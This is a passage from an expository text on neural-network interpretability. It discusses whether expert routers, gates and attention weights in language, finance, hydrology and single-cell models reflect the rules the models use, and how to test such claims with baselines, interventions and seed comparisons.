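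Vectors with similar scores are not always similar. For example, a router that uses only the first entry of each vector gives (1, 0) and (1, 9) identical scores. In five models, Wang and colleagues found that similar vectors had similar scores, but dissimilar vectors could have either similar or different scores. These results support their abstract's claim that similar vectors are sufficient for similar use of experts, but not its claim that they are necessary.

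On this view, explaining why a token went to an expert requires explaining the token's vector, which also reflects the context and, in later layers, what the model is about to write. The last layers of gpt-oss-20b used almost the same experts to read a difficult exam question and a passage about the history of Wimbledon. The choice of experts diverged once the model began to answer the question, so looking only at prompts would not have shown the difference.

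Wang and colleagues also took 60 language models' solutions to 30 competition mathematics problems and compared which experts processed them. Solutions to the same problem by different models shared about 60% of their most-used experts, roughly the same as solutions to different problems by the same model. This suggests that the way a solution is written affects routing about as much as the problem does. It isn't evidence against an expert for mathematics in general, since every text was mathematical.

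Web text and mathematical text tend to have different internal vectors, so they tend to use different experts. But even if an expert is more active on mathematical text overall, the rule "this expert handles mathematics" can still be a poor predictor of where a particular token will go.

### Smaller experts and readable routers

Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026), in *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts*, report experts with much clearer roles. Each expert in their models is as small as possible:

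output = u × s(d·h)

The expert reads the token's vector h along the direction d and applies a fixed function s. It can only add a multiple of the vector u, whatever the token. Multiplying u by the matrix that produces the model's word predictions shows which words the expert promotes. One expert in the last layer promotes "before", "after", "prior" and "earlier".

They call such experts "monosemantic by construction" (having one meaning by design). But a single direction can promote an assortment of words. They inspected the top ten words for all 8,192 experts and found that about 15% had a single clear category and about 65% were moderately mixed. The rest mostly handled very common tokens or turned one kind of word into another.

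They also intervened on some of the clear experts. Blocking an expert for time words reduced the probability of those words by 34%, and blocking a geographic one reduced the probability of place words by 23%. Blocking experts for numbers and for connecting words such as "moreover" had almost no effect, which they attribute to the router rarely choosing those experts on the test prompts. Pushing the router towards an expert for time raised the probability of time words by a median of 321% over 44 prompts.

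Blocking random experts had no effect, but this is a weak control because the model uses only a few of the 1,024 experts in a layer for each token, so a random one would usually have been inactive anyway. Blocking another expert that the router had selected for the same prompt would be a fairer comparison. The test that pushes the router toward an expert shows only what that expert does when active. An expert that makes "before" and "after" more likely predictions will do so when researchers force the model to use it, whatever the router normally selects it for.

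In *Cosine-Similarity Routing with Semantic Anchors for Interpretable Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (2026), the same researchers tried to make the router itself readable. They gave each expert an anchor vector aₑ and scored a token by the cosine of the angle between its vector and the anchor, multiplied by a learned constant τ:

score of expert e = τ × (h·aₑ) / (‖h‖ ‖aₑ‖)

In the first layer, the router sent "film" to an expert that mostly received words such as "film" and "movie", with a weight of 0.95. "December" went mainly to an expert for months. But "positive" went mainly to an expert whose most typical tokens were "is", "Bell" and "Mah", and the similarity score does not explain that choice. An ordinary router also compares each token with one vector per expert, so it is not obvious that the cosine version reveals much more about why a token went to a particular expert.

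Cosine routing did not make the experts more specialised either. Ternovtsii and Bilak trained matched models with cosine and ordinary routers from three random seeds. On an independent measure of how closely an expert's main tokens were related in meaning, cosine routers scored 0.362 and ordinary ones 0.361. Based on the experts' tokens, three language models classified 44 to 54% of experts as specialising in syntax, such as punctuation, suffixes or function words, and 18 to 37% as specialising in meaning.

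The apparently conflicting results come from very different models and tests:

| Work | Parameters | Experts per layer | Main test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lasy and colleagues | About 7 and 20 billion | 64 and 32 large networks | Does a description predict which passages use the expert? |
| Ternovtsii and Bilak, geometric routing | 76–84 million | 1,024 experts with one input and one output direction | Do word probabilities change after an intervention? |
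| Ternovtsii and Bilak, cosine routing | 295 million | 256 small networks | Are the expert's main tokens related? |

A layer with 1,024 tiny experts has less need to combine unrelated topics in a single expert than a layer with 32 large ones. Ternovtsii and Bilak's models also learned mainly from Wikipedia articles, which are less varied than the training data of a large commercial model. Their results show that some experts can have simple roles, but are weak evidence about gpt-oss-20b. Ternovtsii and Bilak do not claim that the causal effects would hold at a larger scale.

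### Experts that overlap

Even an accurate description of one expert may leave out much of what happens to a token, because the router usually selects several. Tian, Xu and Li (2026), in *Beyond Geometric Complementarity*, tested whether the internal vectors sent to different experts occupy clearly separate regions. For each expert in six models, they found the 128 directions that best captured the variation among its tokens. They divided the typical distance between experts by the variation within a single expert's region. The ratios ranged from 0.78 to 1.06, whereas clearly separate regions would give a ratio well above 1.

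The router's choices were still far from arbitrary. Tian and colleagues found that, in every layer they tested, the selected experts' directions captured more of a token's vector than those of alternative sets of experts used equally often. The alternative sets left a median of 1.28 times as much of the vector uncaptured.

Overlapping experts were often useful too. Adding the selected experts one at a time, in order of router score, improved next-word prediction in 24 of 39 comparisons, and the other 15 were inconclusive. Lower-ranked experts usually added less. In the last layer of OLMoE, the second expert lowered the loss by 0.091 and the eighth by 0.003. But in two of the three OLMoE layers, replacing the seven lower-ranked experts together did more damage than replacing the top one. An interpretation based only on the expert with the largest weight would miss much of the computation in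 those layers.

Tian and colleagues applied only linear measures, and only to the vectors that enter the experts. Two experts can receive similar vectors and process them differently, so overlap between their inputs is poor evidence that one of them is redundant.

### Why the induction rule is well supported

Some attention heads follow a simple rule. In a sequence A B … A, an induction head at the second A attends to B and raises the probability that B comes next. For example, if a text mentions "Zorbin Street" and later repeats "Zorbin", the head attends to "Street" and makes it more likely to be the next token.

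Two heads produce this behaviour together. In an earlier layer, one head adds information about the previous token to each position, so the position of "Street" records that "Zorbin" came before it. The induction head's query at the second "Zorbin" matches that record, and the head's value vector carries "Street" forward. The Bau Lab research group traces the discovery of these heads to work on a model with only two attention layers, where researchers could follow the calculation from start to finish.

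Researchers can use the rule for induction heads to predict which attention weight will be large, even in texts nobody has examined. They can also test it on repeated strings of random tokens, where the meaning of the text cannot account for the pattern. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, studied whether these heads explain in-context learning, which is a model's ability to use earlier text to predict later text better. They found strong causal evidence for this in small models made only of attention layers, but mostly correlational evidence in larger models.

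### Heads that do more than one job

In large models, even induction can be looser than the original rule. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool from Anthropic for examining how a head behaves across a broad sample of text. The paper reports a head in Claude 3.5 Haiku that attends from "gleam" to the line break after "dream" in a poem. "Gleam" has not appeared before, but the head matches the "ee" sound at the end of the line and then copies the line break, as an ordinary induction head would. A score that counts only repeated tokens would miss this match.

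Researchers have found that a head's behaviour on broad data rarely matches what a narrow task suggests. Earlier work had identified one head in an early layer as helping to measure the width of a line of text, by attending from one line break to the previous one. On broad data, the same head also connected the parts of long words and the parts of years. In "interpretability", it attends from "ability" to "interpret". The model splits 1776 into "1" and "776", and the head attends from "776" to "1".

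When Luger and colleagues kept a prompt fixed and changed only the year, the head attended strongly for years from 1000 to 1986 but not for later ones. The attention plots and an analysis of the features behind individual scores had both fitted the obvious rule, which is that the head does this for every year from 1000 to 1999, since the model splits them all the same way. Nothing in the examples had suggested a limit, and Luger and colleagues do not explain it.

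A rule proposed for another head did well on a narrow test but was incomplete. Luger and colleagues suspected that the head attends to the item that does not belong. They wrote 185 sentences that each listed five cities as belonging to one country, though one of the five was foreign. In 98% of the sentences, the head attended more strongly from the country's name to the foreign city than to any other city. But on ordinary text, some of the head's strongest examples had no odd one out, and some did not involve places.

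In one of those texts, the head's attention weight from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to the word "a" was 0.87. The text was about a trip to Zambia, and an earlier head had added information about Zambia to the position of "a", so no rule based on the visible words alone could have predicted this attention. When Luger and colleagues replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the weight fell to 0.08, as the rule predicts. The median weight for the other 51 African countries was 0.27, so the pattern held, but much less strongly than with "Ivory Coast".

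These cases come from a few heads, so they don't show how common each kind is. Lin and Chanin (2026) have since made the tool available for more than 36,000 heads in 37 models, in *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs*, which should make broader surveys easier.

### Replacing heads with short programs

Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, expressed rules for attention heads as Python programs. For each head, they recorded its attention weights on simple children's stories and gave a language model a summary of the strongest ones. The language model wrote a program that takes only the text and returns a full set of attention weights. They then showed the model where the program's predictions were best and worst and let it revise the program once. This produced 1,664 programs, one for each head in BERT, GPT-2, TinyLlama and Llama-3B, for about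 $150.

They scored each program by how far its weights Â overlapped with the real weights A:

overlap = Σ min(A, Â) / Σ max(A, Â)

If the real weights on three tokens are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the program gives 0.6, 0.4 and 0, then adding the smaller weight for each token gives 0.8, and adding the larger gives 1.2. The overlap is the first sum divided by the second, about 0.67.

Hayes and colleagues then let each head use whichever program in the collection fitted it best. This was almost never the program written for that head; in TinyLlama, a different program fitted better for 99.9% of heads. The average overlap rose from 0.28 to 0.67 in TinyLlama and from 0.46 to 0.61 in GPT-2. The main text gives higher averages for the best programs, 0.74 for TinyLlama and 0.69 for GPT-2, without explaining the difference. Either way, the language model that wrote the programs was not very good at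 describing individual heads, but many heads resembled a few general patterns, especially attending to the first token.

Hayes and colleagues tested the programs by replacing the models' real attention weights with the programs' weights, starting with the heads where the fit was best. The heads kept their own value vectors, so this tested only the attention weights. They report that replacing a quarter of the heads raised perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next token, by as little as 16% on average. Replacing 30 to 40% of heads caused no significant loss of accuracy on six sets of multiple-choice questions. However, each set had only 200 questions, which gives a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points at an accuracy of 50%, so the test could easily miss a small loss.

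Hayes and colleagues conclude that the programs almost completely capture what up to 30 to 40% of heads do. This goes too far, because many of those heads may have been doing very little. They also tested deleting the same heads. In TinyLlama, deleting up to about a quarter of heads raised perplexity no more than replacing them with programs did. On the multiple-choice questions, deletion and replacement gave nearly indistinguishable results up to about a third of heads in TinyLlama and half in GPT-2. The easiest heads to describe were largely attention sinks, for which "attend to the first token" is an accurate rule but mostly means that the head is inactive.

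The cases where the programs beat deletion are better evidence. The programs raised perplexity less than deletion did at every level tested in GPT-2 and Llama-3B, and in TinyLlama once more than about a quarter of heads were changed. Programs from the wrong category did far worse than deletion, raising perplexity by more than 1,000% when only 5 to 10% of heads were changed, probably because they made nearly inactive heads add unwanted information.

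### Judging a rule by prediction and replacement

A rule can predict almost all of an attention head's weights and still miss the head's purpose. One head in Gemma 7B attends to the previous token if it is an apostrophe, and otherwise to the opening marker. If the head always put its full weight on one token, and the apostrophe case arose once in 100 positions, a program that always chose the opening marker would be right 99 times. Its overlap with the real weights would be 99/101, or about 0.98, even though it left out the only case in which the head does anything useful.

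Replacing the real weights with the program's could reveal the error, but only if the text has enough apostrophes and the model has no other way to do the same job. If the replacement doesn't hurt the model's performance, that result is therefore convincing only when deleting the head does. Both tests need a broad sample of text, since one without years after 1986 would not have revealed the limit that Luger and colleagues found.

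Research on routers has mostly tested only how well their choices can be predicted. Lasy and colleagues tested their descriptions on varied text, but did not use them to choose experts in place of the router. One could test this by sending each token to the experts whose descriptions fit it best and measuring how much the loss rises, compared with sending it to random experts that handle as many tokens. With a precision of 0.47, the current descriptions would probably send many tokens to the wrong experts. The harm to the model's predictions is harder to guess, because the experts overlap and some of the wrong ones might do nearly as well.

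## Does agreement with expert knowledge show that a model uses the rule?

A model's weights can match expert knowledge even if its output does not depend on the rule that the weights suggest. In finance, hydrology and biology, specialists already know what a good model should rely on, and people readily accept weights that match this knowledge as the model's reasons. But this knowledge is about markets, rivers and cells, not about how the model works. Nobody knows in advance what expert 7 of a language model should do, so people have to test a rule about it by checking whether it predicts where tokens go.

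### A gate that followed financial theory

Wang and Wang (2019), in *Residual Switching Network for Portfolio Optimization*, trained a network to predict which of about 2,000 US stocks would have above-median returns over the next month. They drew on two well-known patterns in stock prices: momentum, the tendency of past winners to keep winning, and reversal, the tendency of gains and losses to be undone. They expected momentum to work better in calm, rising markets and reversal in volatile, falling ones.

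Their network has two parts with six layers each. The main part reads 33 features of a stock: 12 monthly returns, 20 daily returns and a flag for January. The switching part reads 41 features of the whole market and produces 33 softmax weights m. The network multiplies the last hidden layer h of the main part by these weights, entry by entry, so the output layer receives

(m₁h₁, m₂h₂, …, m₃₃h₃₃)

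The VIX is an index of how volatile investors expect the US stock market to be. When it spiked in 2008, 2010, 2011 and 2015, the weight on reversal rose to as much as 0.8 and the weight on momentum dipped. Over the whole period, the VIX correlated at 23% with the reversal weight and −19% with the momentum weight. Wang and Wang concluded that the network shifts attention from momentum to reversal when the market becomes volatile.

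All 41 of the gate's inputs are measures of market volatility, such as past variances of the S&P 500 index and past values of the VIX, so any variation in its weights had to depend on volatility and not on interest rates or company profits. This left mainly the direction open, since the gate could have given more weight to momentum in volatile markets instead of reversal. The dip in the momentum weight adds little evidence, because once reversal has a weight of 0.8, the other weights must add up to 0.2.

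The correlations are also modest. A linear fit to the VIX would account for only about 5% of the variation in the reversal weight. The labels "momentum" and "reversal" are uncertain too, because the weights apply to hidden units, and earlier layers have already mixed the features in those units.

Three of the four episodes fall in 2008 to 2012, which Wang and Wang count as in-sample, so only the one in 2015 could show that the pattern extends to new data. They report neither the weights from several random seeds nor an intervention on the gate, such as fixing the 33 weights at their averages. They did compare the network with one without a switching part. The average out-of-sample Sharpe ratio, which divides the return above the risk-free rate by its standard deviation, was 2.22 with switching and 1.77 without. But the other network had 22 layers instead of six and a different form of attention,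 so the gate may not explain the difference. The advantage also came entirely from 2016, when the ratios were 2.52 with switching and −0.98 without. Excluding that year, the averages would be 2.15 and 2.45.

### How much is a sensible pattern worth?

Bayes' rule gives a way to weigh this kind of evidence:

odds after = odds before × P(pattern if the model uses the rule) / P(pattern if it does not)

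A sensible pattern supports the rule only to the extent that it would be less likely if the model did not use the rule.

Suppose volatility is the only input to the gate in the bottled-water model, and an analyst starts with even odds that the forecasts depend on the rule "trust recent data in turbulent times". If they do, the gate will very probably rise with volatility, say with a probability of 0.95. If they don't, perhaps because the two forecasts being blended are nearly always the same, the gate will still either rise or fall with volatility, and it will rise about half the time. The likelihood ratio is 0.95 / 0.5 = 1.9, so seeing the gate rise increases the probability that the forecasts depend on the rule from 50% to only 66%.

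Now suppose the gate has 20 unrelated inputs, and the analyst finds that it follows volatility most closely and in the expected direction. That would happen by chance about once in 40 times. The ratio becomes 0.95 / 0.025 = 38, and the probability rises to 97%. The plot could be identical in both cases, but it is better evidence in the second because many more possible results would have contradicted the theory.

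Searching for a match can undo this advantage. If an analyst looks through 100 independent gates of this kind, the probability that at least one matches by chance is 1 − 0.975¹⁰⁰, or about 92%. The ratio for "I found a gate that follows the rule" is then at most 1.09. Large transformers have hundreds of attention heads to search.

A theory flexible enough to explain opposite patterns has a similar effect. A planner could also defend the opposite rule for bottled water, because recent sales are noisy in turbulent times and the seasonal pattern is safer. If the analyst would have found either direction sensible, a sensible pattern was almost certain to appear and is almost no evidence that the model uses the rule.

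Expert knowledge can justify a higher prior probability that a model uses a particular rule. Training tends to find rules that improve forecasts, so a model is more likely to have learned a rule that works in the world than an arbitrary one. But an analyst who has already counted the theory in the prior should not count it again because a plot of the weights matches it.

Rasiya Koya and Roy (2025), in *Efficacy of Temporal Fusion Transformers for Runoff Simulation*, trained Temporal Fusion Transformers to simulate river flow in 531 US catchments (areas that drain to a single point). The 15 daily weather inputs were five variables, each from three data sources. Precipitation received the most selection weight, followed by solar radiation. They call precipitation's top rank "reasonably expected", since precipitation is the only water that enters a catchment.

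The three precipitation series seem to have taken the top three places, and a random ranking would put them there only once in 455 times. The weights therefore probably carry some information about the inputs, and a gross error such as mislabelled columns is unlikely. But any accurate runoff model has to use precipitation, so even a rough guide to importance would probably rank it first. The rest of the ranking could still be of little use, as in the load forecaster for the building in Palermo.

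Rasiya Koya and Roy do rely on the rest of the ranking. Daymet received more weight than the other two sources of precipitation data, and they suggest that it may be more reliable. However, all three sources estimate the same rain and snow, so how the weight is divided among them may matter as little as it did for the two nearby weather stations. They also say that radiation outranked temperature because it more directly measures the energy that melts snow. If temperature had ranked higher, they could have explained that by pointing out that it determines whether precipitation falls as snow. They trained ten networks from different random seeds but do not report whether the order of the sources was the same in each.

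### Untrained networks as a null hypothesis

Analysts can estimate how likely a sensible pattern would be without the rule by building networks that cannot have learned the rule and counting how often the pattern appears. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that researchers should do this routinely. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Because a standard analysis tested many locations in the salmon's brain without correcting for the number of tests, some seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures.

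The paper collects cases in which explanation methods gave plausible results for neural networks with random parameters. It also reports an experiment in which researchers trained probes, simple classifiers that try to predict something from a network's internal vectors, to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. Probes on every layer of a trained BERT model did much better than guessing. But when the researchers repeated the analysis on 100 copies of BERT with random parameters, probes on the trained model did not do significantly better at any layer, although the later layers trended that way. Random layers scramble information about the words without destroying it, so a probe can still learn from it.

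The significance test is simple. If B random networks go through the same analysis, then

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) / (B + 1)

If four of 100 random networks match the trained one, p is 5/101, or just under 0.05. With only 20 random networks, the smallest possible p is 1/21, also just under 0.05.

So the trained network should be compared with a null network that keeps everything that could produce the pattern for uninteresting reasons and lacks only what the interpretation claims, rather than with guessing. *The Dead Salmons* gives an example with Pythia-160M, a small language model, and probes that predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The model's word vectors alone explained about 45% of the variation in location. The claim was about what the later layers add, so the researchers kept the trained word vectors and randomised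 only those layers. In this null network, the explained share fell to about 38% by the last layer. The trained final layers did significantly better, which suggests that they contribute something about geography, but much less than a comparison with guessing would imply.

For Wang and Wang's gate, a better null than an untrained network would be one retrained after shuffling which market conditions go with which months of stock returns. An untrained network would only test whether training changed the gate, which nobody doubts. The shuffling would use long blocks of months because volatility persists. The gate's input would still be only volatility, but the gate could not learn which signals work in volatile markets. If many of these retrained networks also put more weight on reversal when the VIX is high, the original pattern is little evidence of what the network learned from returns.

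Whether agreement with expert knowledge looks meaningful can depend on the null it is compared with. Rezaei Jafari, Lazard and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution-Based Diagnostics for Single-Cell Foundation Models*, simulated cells with 128 genes and a known network of which genes regulate which. They trained a model to predict what happens when one gene is perturbed, and scored the links between genes with a method that traces each prediction back to the inputs. To imitate incomplete expert knowledge, they checked the scores against only the known links from each perturbed gene to the six genes that responded most. Agreement was much higher than with randomly chosen targets or shuffled perturbations, but no higher than with random regulatory networks in which every gene kept its number of incoming and outgoing links. The scores picked out genes that respond strongly but did not show which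 of them the perturbed gene regulates directly.

### Attention that matches known biology

*Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (Kendiukhov, 2026) reports the same difficulty with attention weights in scGPT and Geneformer, two transformers trained on the gene activity of millions of single cells. Each token represents a gene, and biologists often read a large attention weight between two genes as a sign that one regulates the other.

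Most of the results are AUROCs (areas under the receiver operating characteristic curve). An AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case has a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counted as half. It is 0.5 for random scores and 1 for a perfect ranking. For example, if two genes that respond to a perturbation have scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three unresponsive genes have scores of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1, the responding gene has the higher score in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83.

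Geneformer's attention agreed with known biology, matching a database of protein interactions in the first layer (AUROC 0.64) and a database of gene regulation in layer 15 (AUROC 0.75). A biologist could easily conclude that the model processes protein interactions in its early layers and gene regulation in its later ones.

Kendiukhov then tested whether attention could predict the results of 280 experiments in which researchers had suppressed one gene in a line of leukaemia cells and recorded which others changed. Attention from layer 13, chosen beforehand using other data, had an AUROC of 0.704, while a simple correlation between the genes' activity had 0.703. Three statistics of the responding gene alone, such as how much its activity varies from cell to cell, had AUROCs between 0.81 and 0.88. They work without the identity of the suppressed gene because some genes respond detectably to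 many different perturbations. Together, the three statistics reached 0.895, and adding attention lowered this by 0.0004.

In a second cell type, attention scored higher than correlation (0.747 to 0.658), but the variance of each gene's activity alone scored 0.866. Without that simpler baseline, attention's lead over correlation would have looked like evidence that attention had captured gene regulation.

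Attention scores can also match the regulation database by favouring regulators with many known targets. In the leukaemia cells, attention matched the database with an AUROC of 0.66, compared with 0.63 for shuffled versions that kept each gene's number of links. The match with the real database was significantly better, but most of its advantage over 0.5 did not depend on which genes the regulators were linked to.

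The evidence from removing heads is harder to interpret. Kendiukhov ranked Geneformer's 324 heads by how well their attention matched known regulation. Removing the top 50 lowered the AUROC for the suppression experiments from 0.704 to 0.701, which was not a significant change. Removing 20 random heads lowered it more, to 0.697. This suggests that the "regulatory" heads were unimportant for the task. However, the score of 0.704 with no heads removed is the score of the attention weights in layer 13, and removing all the heads in layer 14 did not change it at all. If the score was always read from layer 13, removing heads in later layers could not have affected it. Attention matched regulation best in late layers, so the test may have missed the effect of some top-ranked heads.

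The AUROC also doesn't measure the model's output. Kendiukhov found that making attention uniform in the top-ranked heads changed Geneformer's output 23 times as much as doing the same to random heads. The "regulatory" heads apparently do affect the model's output, even though removing them did not make its attention worse at predicting these experiments.

The journal version, *Systematic evaluation of single-cell foundation model interpretability* (Kendiukhov, 2026), makes the narrower claim that attention contains some information about regulation but adds nothing to this particular prediction. A real regulatory link can produce little change in the target gene if other genes compensate, so failure on the experiments does not show that the links are false. Kendiukhov also simulated data in which links between genes determined the response. The same analysis detected these links easily,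 so it was able to find a contribution from pairs of genes. For the new version, Kendiukhov also repeated the removal test in scGPT, measuring how well attention still matched known regulation. Removing the top 20 heads lowered the AUROC by 0.04 to 0.10, depending on the tissue, but not consistently more than removing 20 random heads.

### When expert knowledge exposes a problem

Disagreement with expert knowledge can be more informative than agreement. Ali (2026), in *Rigorous validation of graph-based network analysis reappraises biologically coherent ADHD-associated transcriptomic modules*, trained a network with attention between genes to distinguish people with and without attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder from blood samples. Several of the genes that attention favoured most consistently were more active in samples where marker genes for several unrelated blood cell types were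 too. A gene with a specific role in one cell type should not show this pattern, but a technical factor such as the total amount of RNA could produce it. Someone who did not know the marker genes would have seen only a plausible list of genes.

Other evidence counted against reading the attention weights as reasons. Across 475 genes, the attention ranking had a correlation of −0.35 with permutation importance (the loss of accuracy from shuffling a gene's values), and among the top 100 genes it was −0.57. Genes with more attention tended to matter less to the predictions. But the study had only 76 participants, and the network may have learned little about the disorder. Its AUROC was 0.644, compared with an average of 0.613 for networks trained on shuffled diagnoses, a difference that was not significant (p = 0.327). The shuffled networks scored well above 0.5 probably because Ali chose the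 best point in training using the same data that measured performance, so comparing the original network with 0.5 would have made it look better than it was.

If a model uses a sensible rule and its weights reveal that rule, the weights are unlikely to show an implausible pattern. Such a pattern is therefore evidence against at least one of those assumptions, but it doesn't show which is wrong. In Ali's network, the permutation results suggest that the weights tracked a technical factor that the model may not have used for its predictions. Expert knowledge can also be wrong or incomplete. Databases of gene regulation contain only a fraction of the real links, so a large weight on an unlisted pair could be an error or a discovery.

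Expert knowledge also helps identify individual predictions to check. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared the genes behind models' predictions of blood cell subtypes with established marker genes. The match was closer for correct predictions than for incorrect ones, so a poor match could be a reason to recheck a prediction.

Knowing how the data were prepared can also reveal a possible shortcut. The Cell2Sentence models in that study take each cell as input in the form of a list of genes ordered from most to least active. The genes near the start of the list contributed most to the predictions, so the models might have relied on a gene's position instead of its identity. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues point out that the most active genes may also be the most informative, so the pattern alone does not establish a shortcut. Moving a marker gene down the list while keeping the other genes in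 order would help distinguish the two explanations.

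## Do models trained from different random seeds learn the same weights?

Suppose the supermarket chain retrains its bottled-water model with a new random seed. The new model forecasts just as accurately, but its gate value falls in volatile weeks, whereas the old model's rose. An analyst who compares only the gates can't tell whether the two models work differently or do the same thing with different internal values.

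### Why equally accurate models differ inside

Training optimizes a model's predictions, and many different models can predict almost equally well. Ning, Ong and colleagues (2021), in *Shapley variable importance clouds for interpretable machine learning*, count a model as good enough if its loss is within 5% of the best model's. They generated 350 such models to predict which intensive-care patients would die within 24 hours. The models were logistic regressions with one coefficient per variable, yet they differed in which variables they relied on most. Creatinine, a blood marker of kidney function, ranked 13th of 21 variables on average but was in the top seven in 19 models. The researchers made the models by randomly varying the best model's coefficients, so 19 in 350 is not an estimate of how often retraining would rank creatinine that high.

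Correlated inputs are a common cause of such differences. If two inputs carry nearly the same information, a model can use either, and chance may decide which. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) trained 50 decision-tree models on measurements of breast tumours and ranked the measurements by SHAP value. A measure of perimeter and a measure of area, with a correlation of 0.98, swapped places in 48% of comparisons between models, close to the 50% expected by chance. Another pair had a correlation of 0.82 but swapped in only 2%, because one was clearly more useful. Rankings are therefore unstable when inputs are both correlated and similarly useful.

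Small neural networks were less stable than the trees. For the networks, 87% of pairs of measurements changed order in more than 10% of comparisons, compared with 37% of pairs for the trees. However, each seed also changed which patients were in the training and test data. When Caraker and colleagues held the data fixed, the figure for the trees fell to 23%.

Experts can be interchangeable too. *Router Drift Control* (2026) describes a router that can send a token to either of two experts with the same weight. If both experts would produce the same output, the model's prediction is the same either way. But training updates only the chosen expert, so a chance difference early in training could grow into a lasting one.

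Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026), in *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts*, found that the choice of router made little difference to small language models. They trained five router designs from three seeds each, and all 15 models had a perplexity between 33.9 and 34.7. A router whose random expert vectors were frozen during training reached 35.0, although they tried it with only one seed. The experts apparently learned to work with whatever tokens they received.

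### Matching experts before comparing their gates

The numbering of experts is arbitrary. Suppose that in run A of the bottled-water model, expert 1 learns to forecast from recent sales and expert 2 from the season, while in run B they learn the opposite roles. The two models are otherwise identical.

| Gate on expert 1 | Calm week | Volatile week |
|---|---|---|
| Run A | 0.27 | 0.82 |
| Run B | 0.73 | 0.18 |
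| Average without matching | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Average after swapping the labels in run B | 0.27 | 0.82 |

Without matching, the two gates seem to follow opposite rules, and their average seems to ignore volatility. Both impressions come from the labels.

With two experts, an analyst can see which one follows recent sales. Larger models need a systematic method, such as the one in *Path-Constrained Mixture-of-Experts* (2026). It counts how often each possible pair of experts receives the same token, and then uses the Hungarian algorithm to find the one-to-one pairing with the highest total. The paper applies this to successive layers of one model, but it would also work between runs. Suppose 1,000 tokens pass through two models with two experts each:

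| | Run B, expert 1 | Run B, expert 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Run A, expert 1 | 60 | 440 |
| Run A, expert 2 | 430 | 70 |

Pairing expert 1 in each run with expert 2 in the other accounts for 870 tokens, while keeping the original labels accounts for 130.

Matching can also make two runs look more alike than they are. The algorithm picks the pairing in which the routers agree most, so it will find some agreement even between unrelated models. It is safer to match the experts on one set of texts and compare their gates on another, or to match them by their outputs instead of by which tokens they receive.

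### Measuring agreement

Suppose two runs of a sales model give four inputs these average weights:

| Input | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| Past sales | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Temperature | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Promotion | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Holiday | 0.05 | 0.15 |

The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares each set of weights, P and Q, with their average M:

JSD = ½ Σᵢ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/mᵢ) + ½ Σᵢ qᵢ ln(qᵢ/mᵢ)

Here M is 0.40, 0.40, 0.10 and 0.10, and the divergence is 0.05. The maximum possible divergence is 0.69, so by this measure the runs are very similar.

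Rank correlation ignores the sizes of the weights. The runs put four of the six pairs of inputs in the same order and two in opposite orders, so Kendall's τ is (4 − 2)/6, or 0.33. Spearman's correlation, which uses the squared differences between ranks, is 0.60.

The third measure is the Jaccard similarity between the two runs' lists of top inputs, which is the number of inputs on both lists divided by the number on at least one. For the top two inputs it is 1, because past sales and temperature are the top two in both runs. For the top three it is 2/4 = 0.5, and for the single top input it is 0.

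The same two runs therefore agree almost perfectly or not at all, depending on the measure. An analyst should choose the measure that fits the claim. If a report names the main driver of sales, the analyst should check whether the top input is the same in every run, because a low divergence does not show that it is.

### Unstable attention in text classifiers

Madhyastha and Jain (2019), in *On Model Stability as a Function of Random Seed*, tested the kind of text classifier at the centre of the 2019 dispute over attention. They trained each model from ten seeds on reviews, news, tweets and medical records, and compared the 20% of words that received the most attention in each text. On average, 40 to 60% of these words differed between seeds. Two random selections of 20% of the words in a long text would differ in about 80% of their words, so the models agreed more than chance but much less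 than a reader might assume from a single heatmap. Attention was especially unstable on the diabetes records, where Wiegreffe and Pinter also found large differences between seeds.

Rankings from gradients and from LIME, which fits a simple model around each prediction, varied in much the same way. This suggests that the instability was not limited to attention, and that models trained from different seeds actually responded to different words.

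As a remedy, Madhyastha and Jain kept a running average of the model's parameters during training and restarted each pass through the data from that average. This reduced the standard deviation of accuracy across seeds by 72% on average. It also made the attention weights more similar across seeds. In one case, the relative entropy between runs, which measures how much their weights differ, fell by about 60%. Accuracy mostly stayed the same or rose slightly, though one type of model's accuracy on the diabetes records fell from 87.4% to 85.9%.

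Hu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *SEAT*, trained attention weights specifically to be stable. Their method starts from a model with ordinary attention weights w and learns replacement weights w̃ that minimise

D₁(y(w̃), y(w)) + λ₁ max D₂(y(w̃), y(w̃ + δ)) + λ₂ L(w, w̃)

Here y is the prediction, and D₁ and D₂ measure differences between predictions. The first term keeps the predictions close to those of the original model. The second penalises the largest change in prediction that a small disturbance δ to the weights can cause. The third keeps the most heavily weighted words similar to those under ordinary attention.

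The new weights were much more stable when the input changed. When Hu and colleagues replaced one word in film-review sentences with a close synonym, the divergence between BERT's attention before and after was 0.315 with ordinary weights and about 0.000002 with SEAT. F1 fell only from 0.912 to 0.907. Their evidence on random seeds is more limited. They plotted the divergences between seeds for one type of recurrent network, which were visibly smaller with SEAT on three datasets, but gave no summary figures.

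Hu and colleagues treat stability as part of what makes an explanation faithful, but stability is not enough. A model that always put equal weight on every word would be perfectly stable, yet its weights would not show which words mattered. Two of SEAT's three terms also illustrate the problem. The third term preserves the ranking from ordinary attention, so if that ranking is wrong, SEAT will tend to copy the error. The second rewards the model for giving the same prediction when its weights change slightly, whereas Jain and Wallace had taken predictions that survive changes to the weights as evidence against attention as an explanation. SEAT also did better than ordinary attention in tests of how well the weights identify the words that affect the prediction, which is better evidence of faithfulness than its stability.

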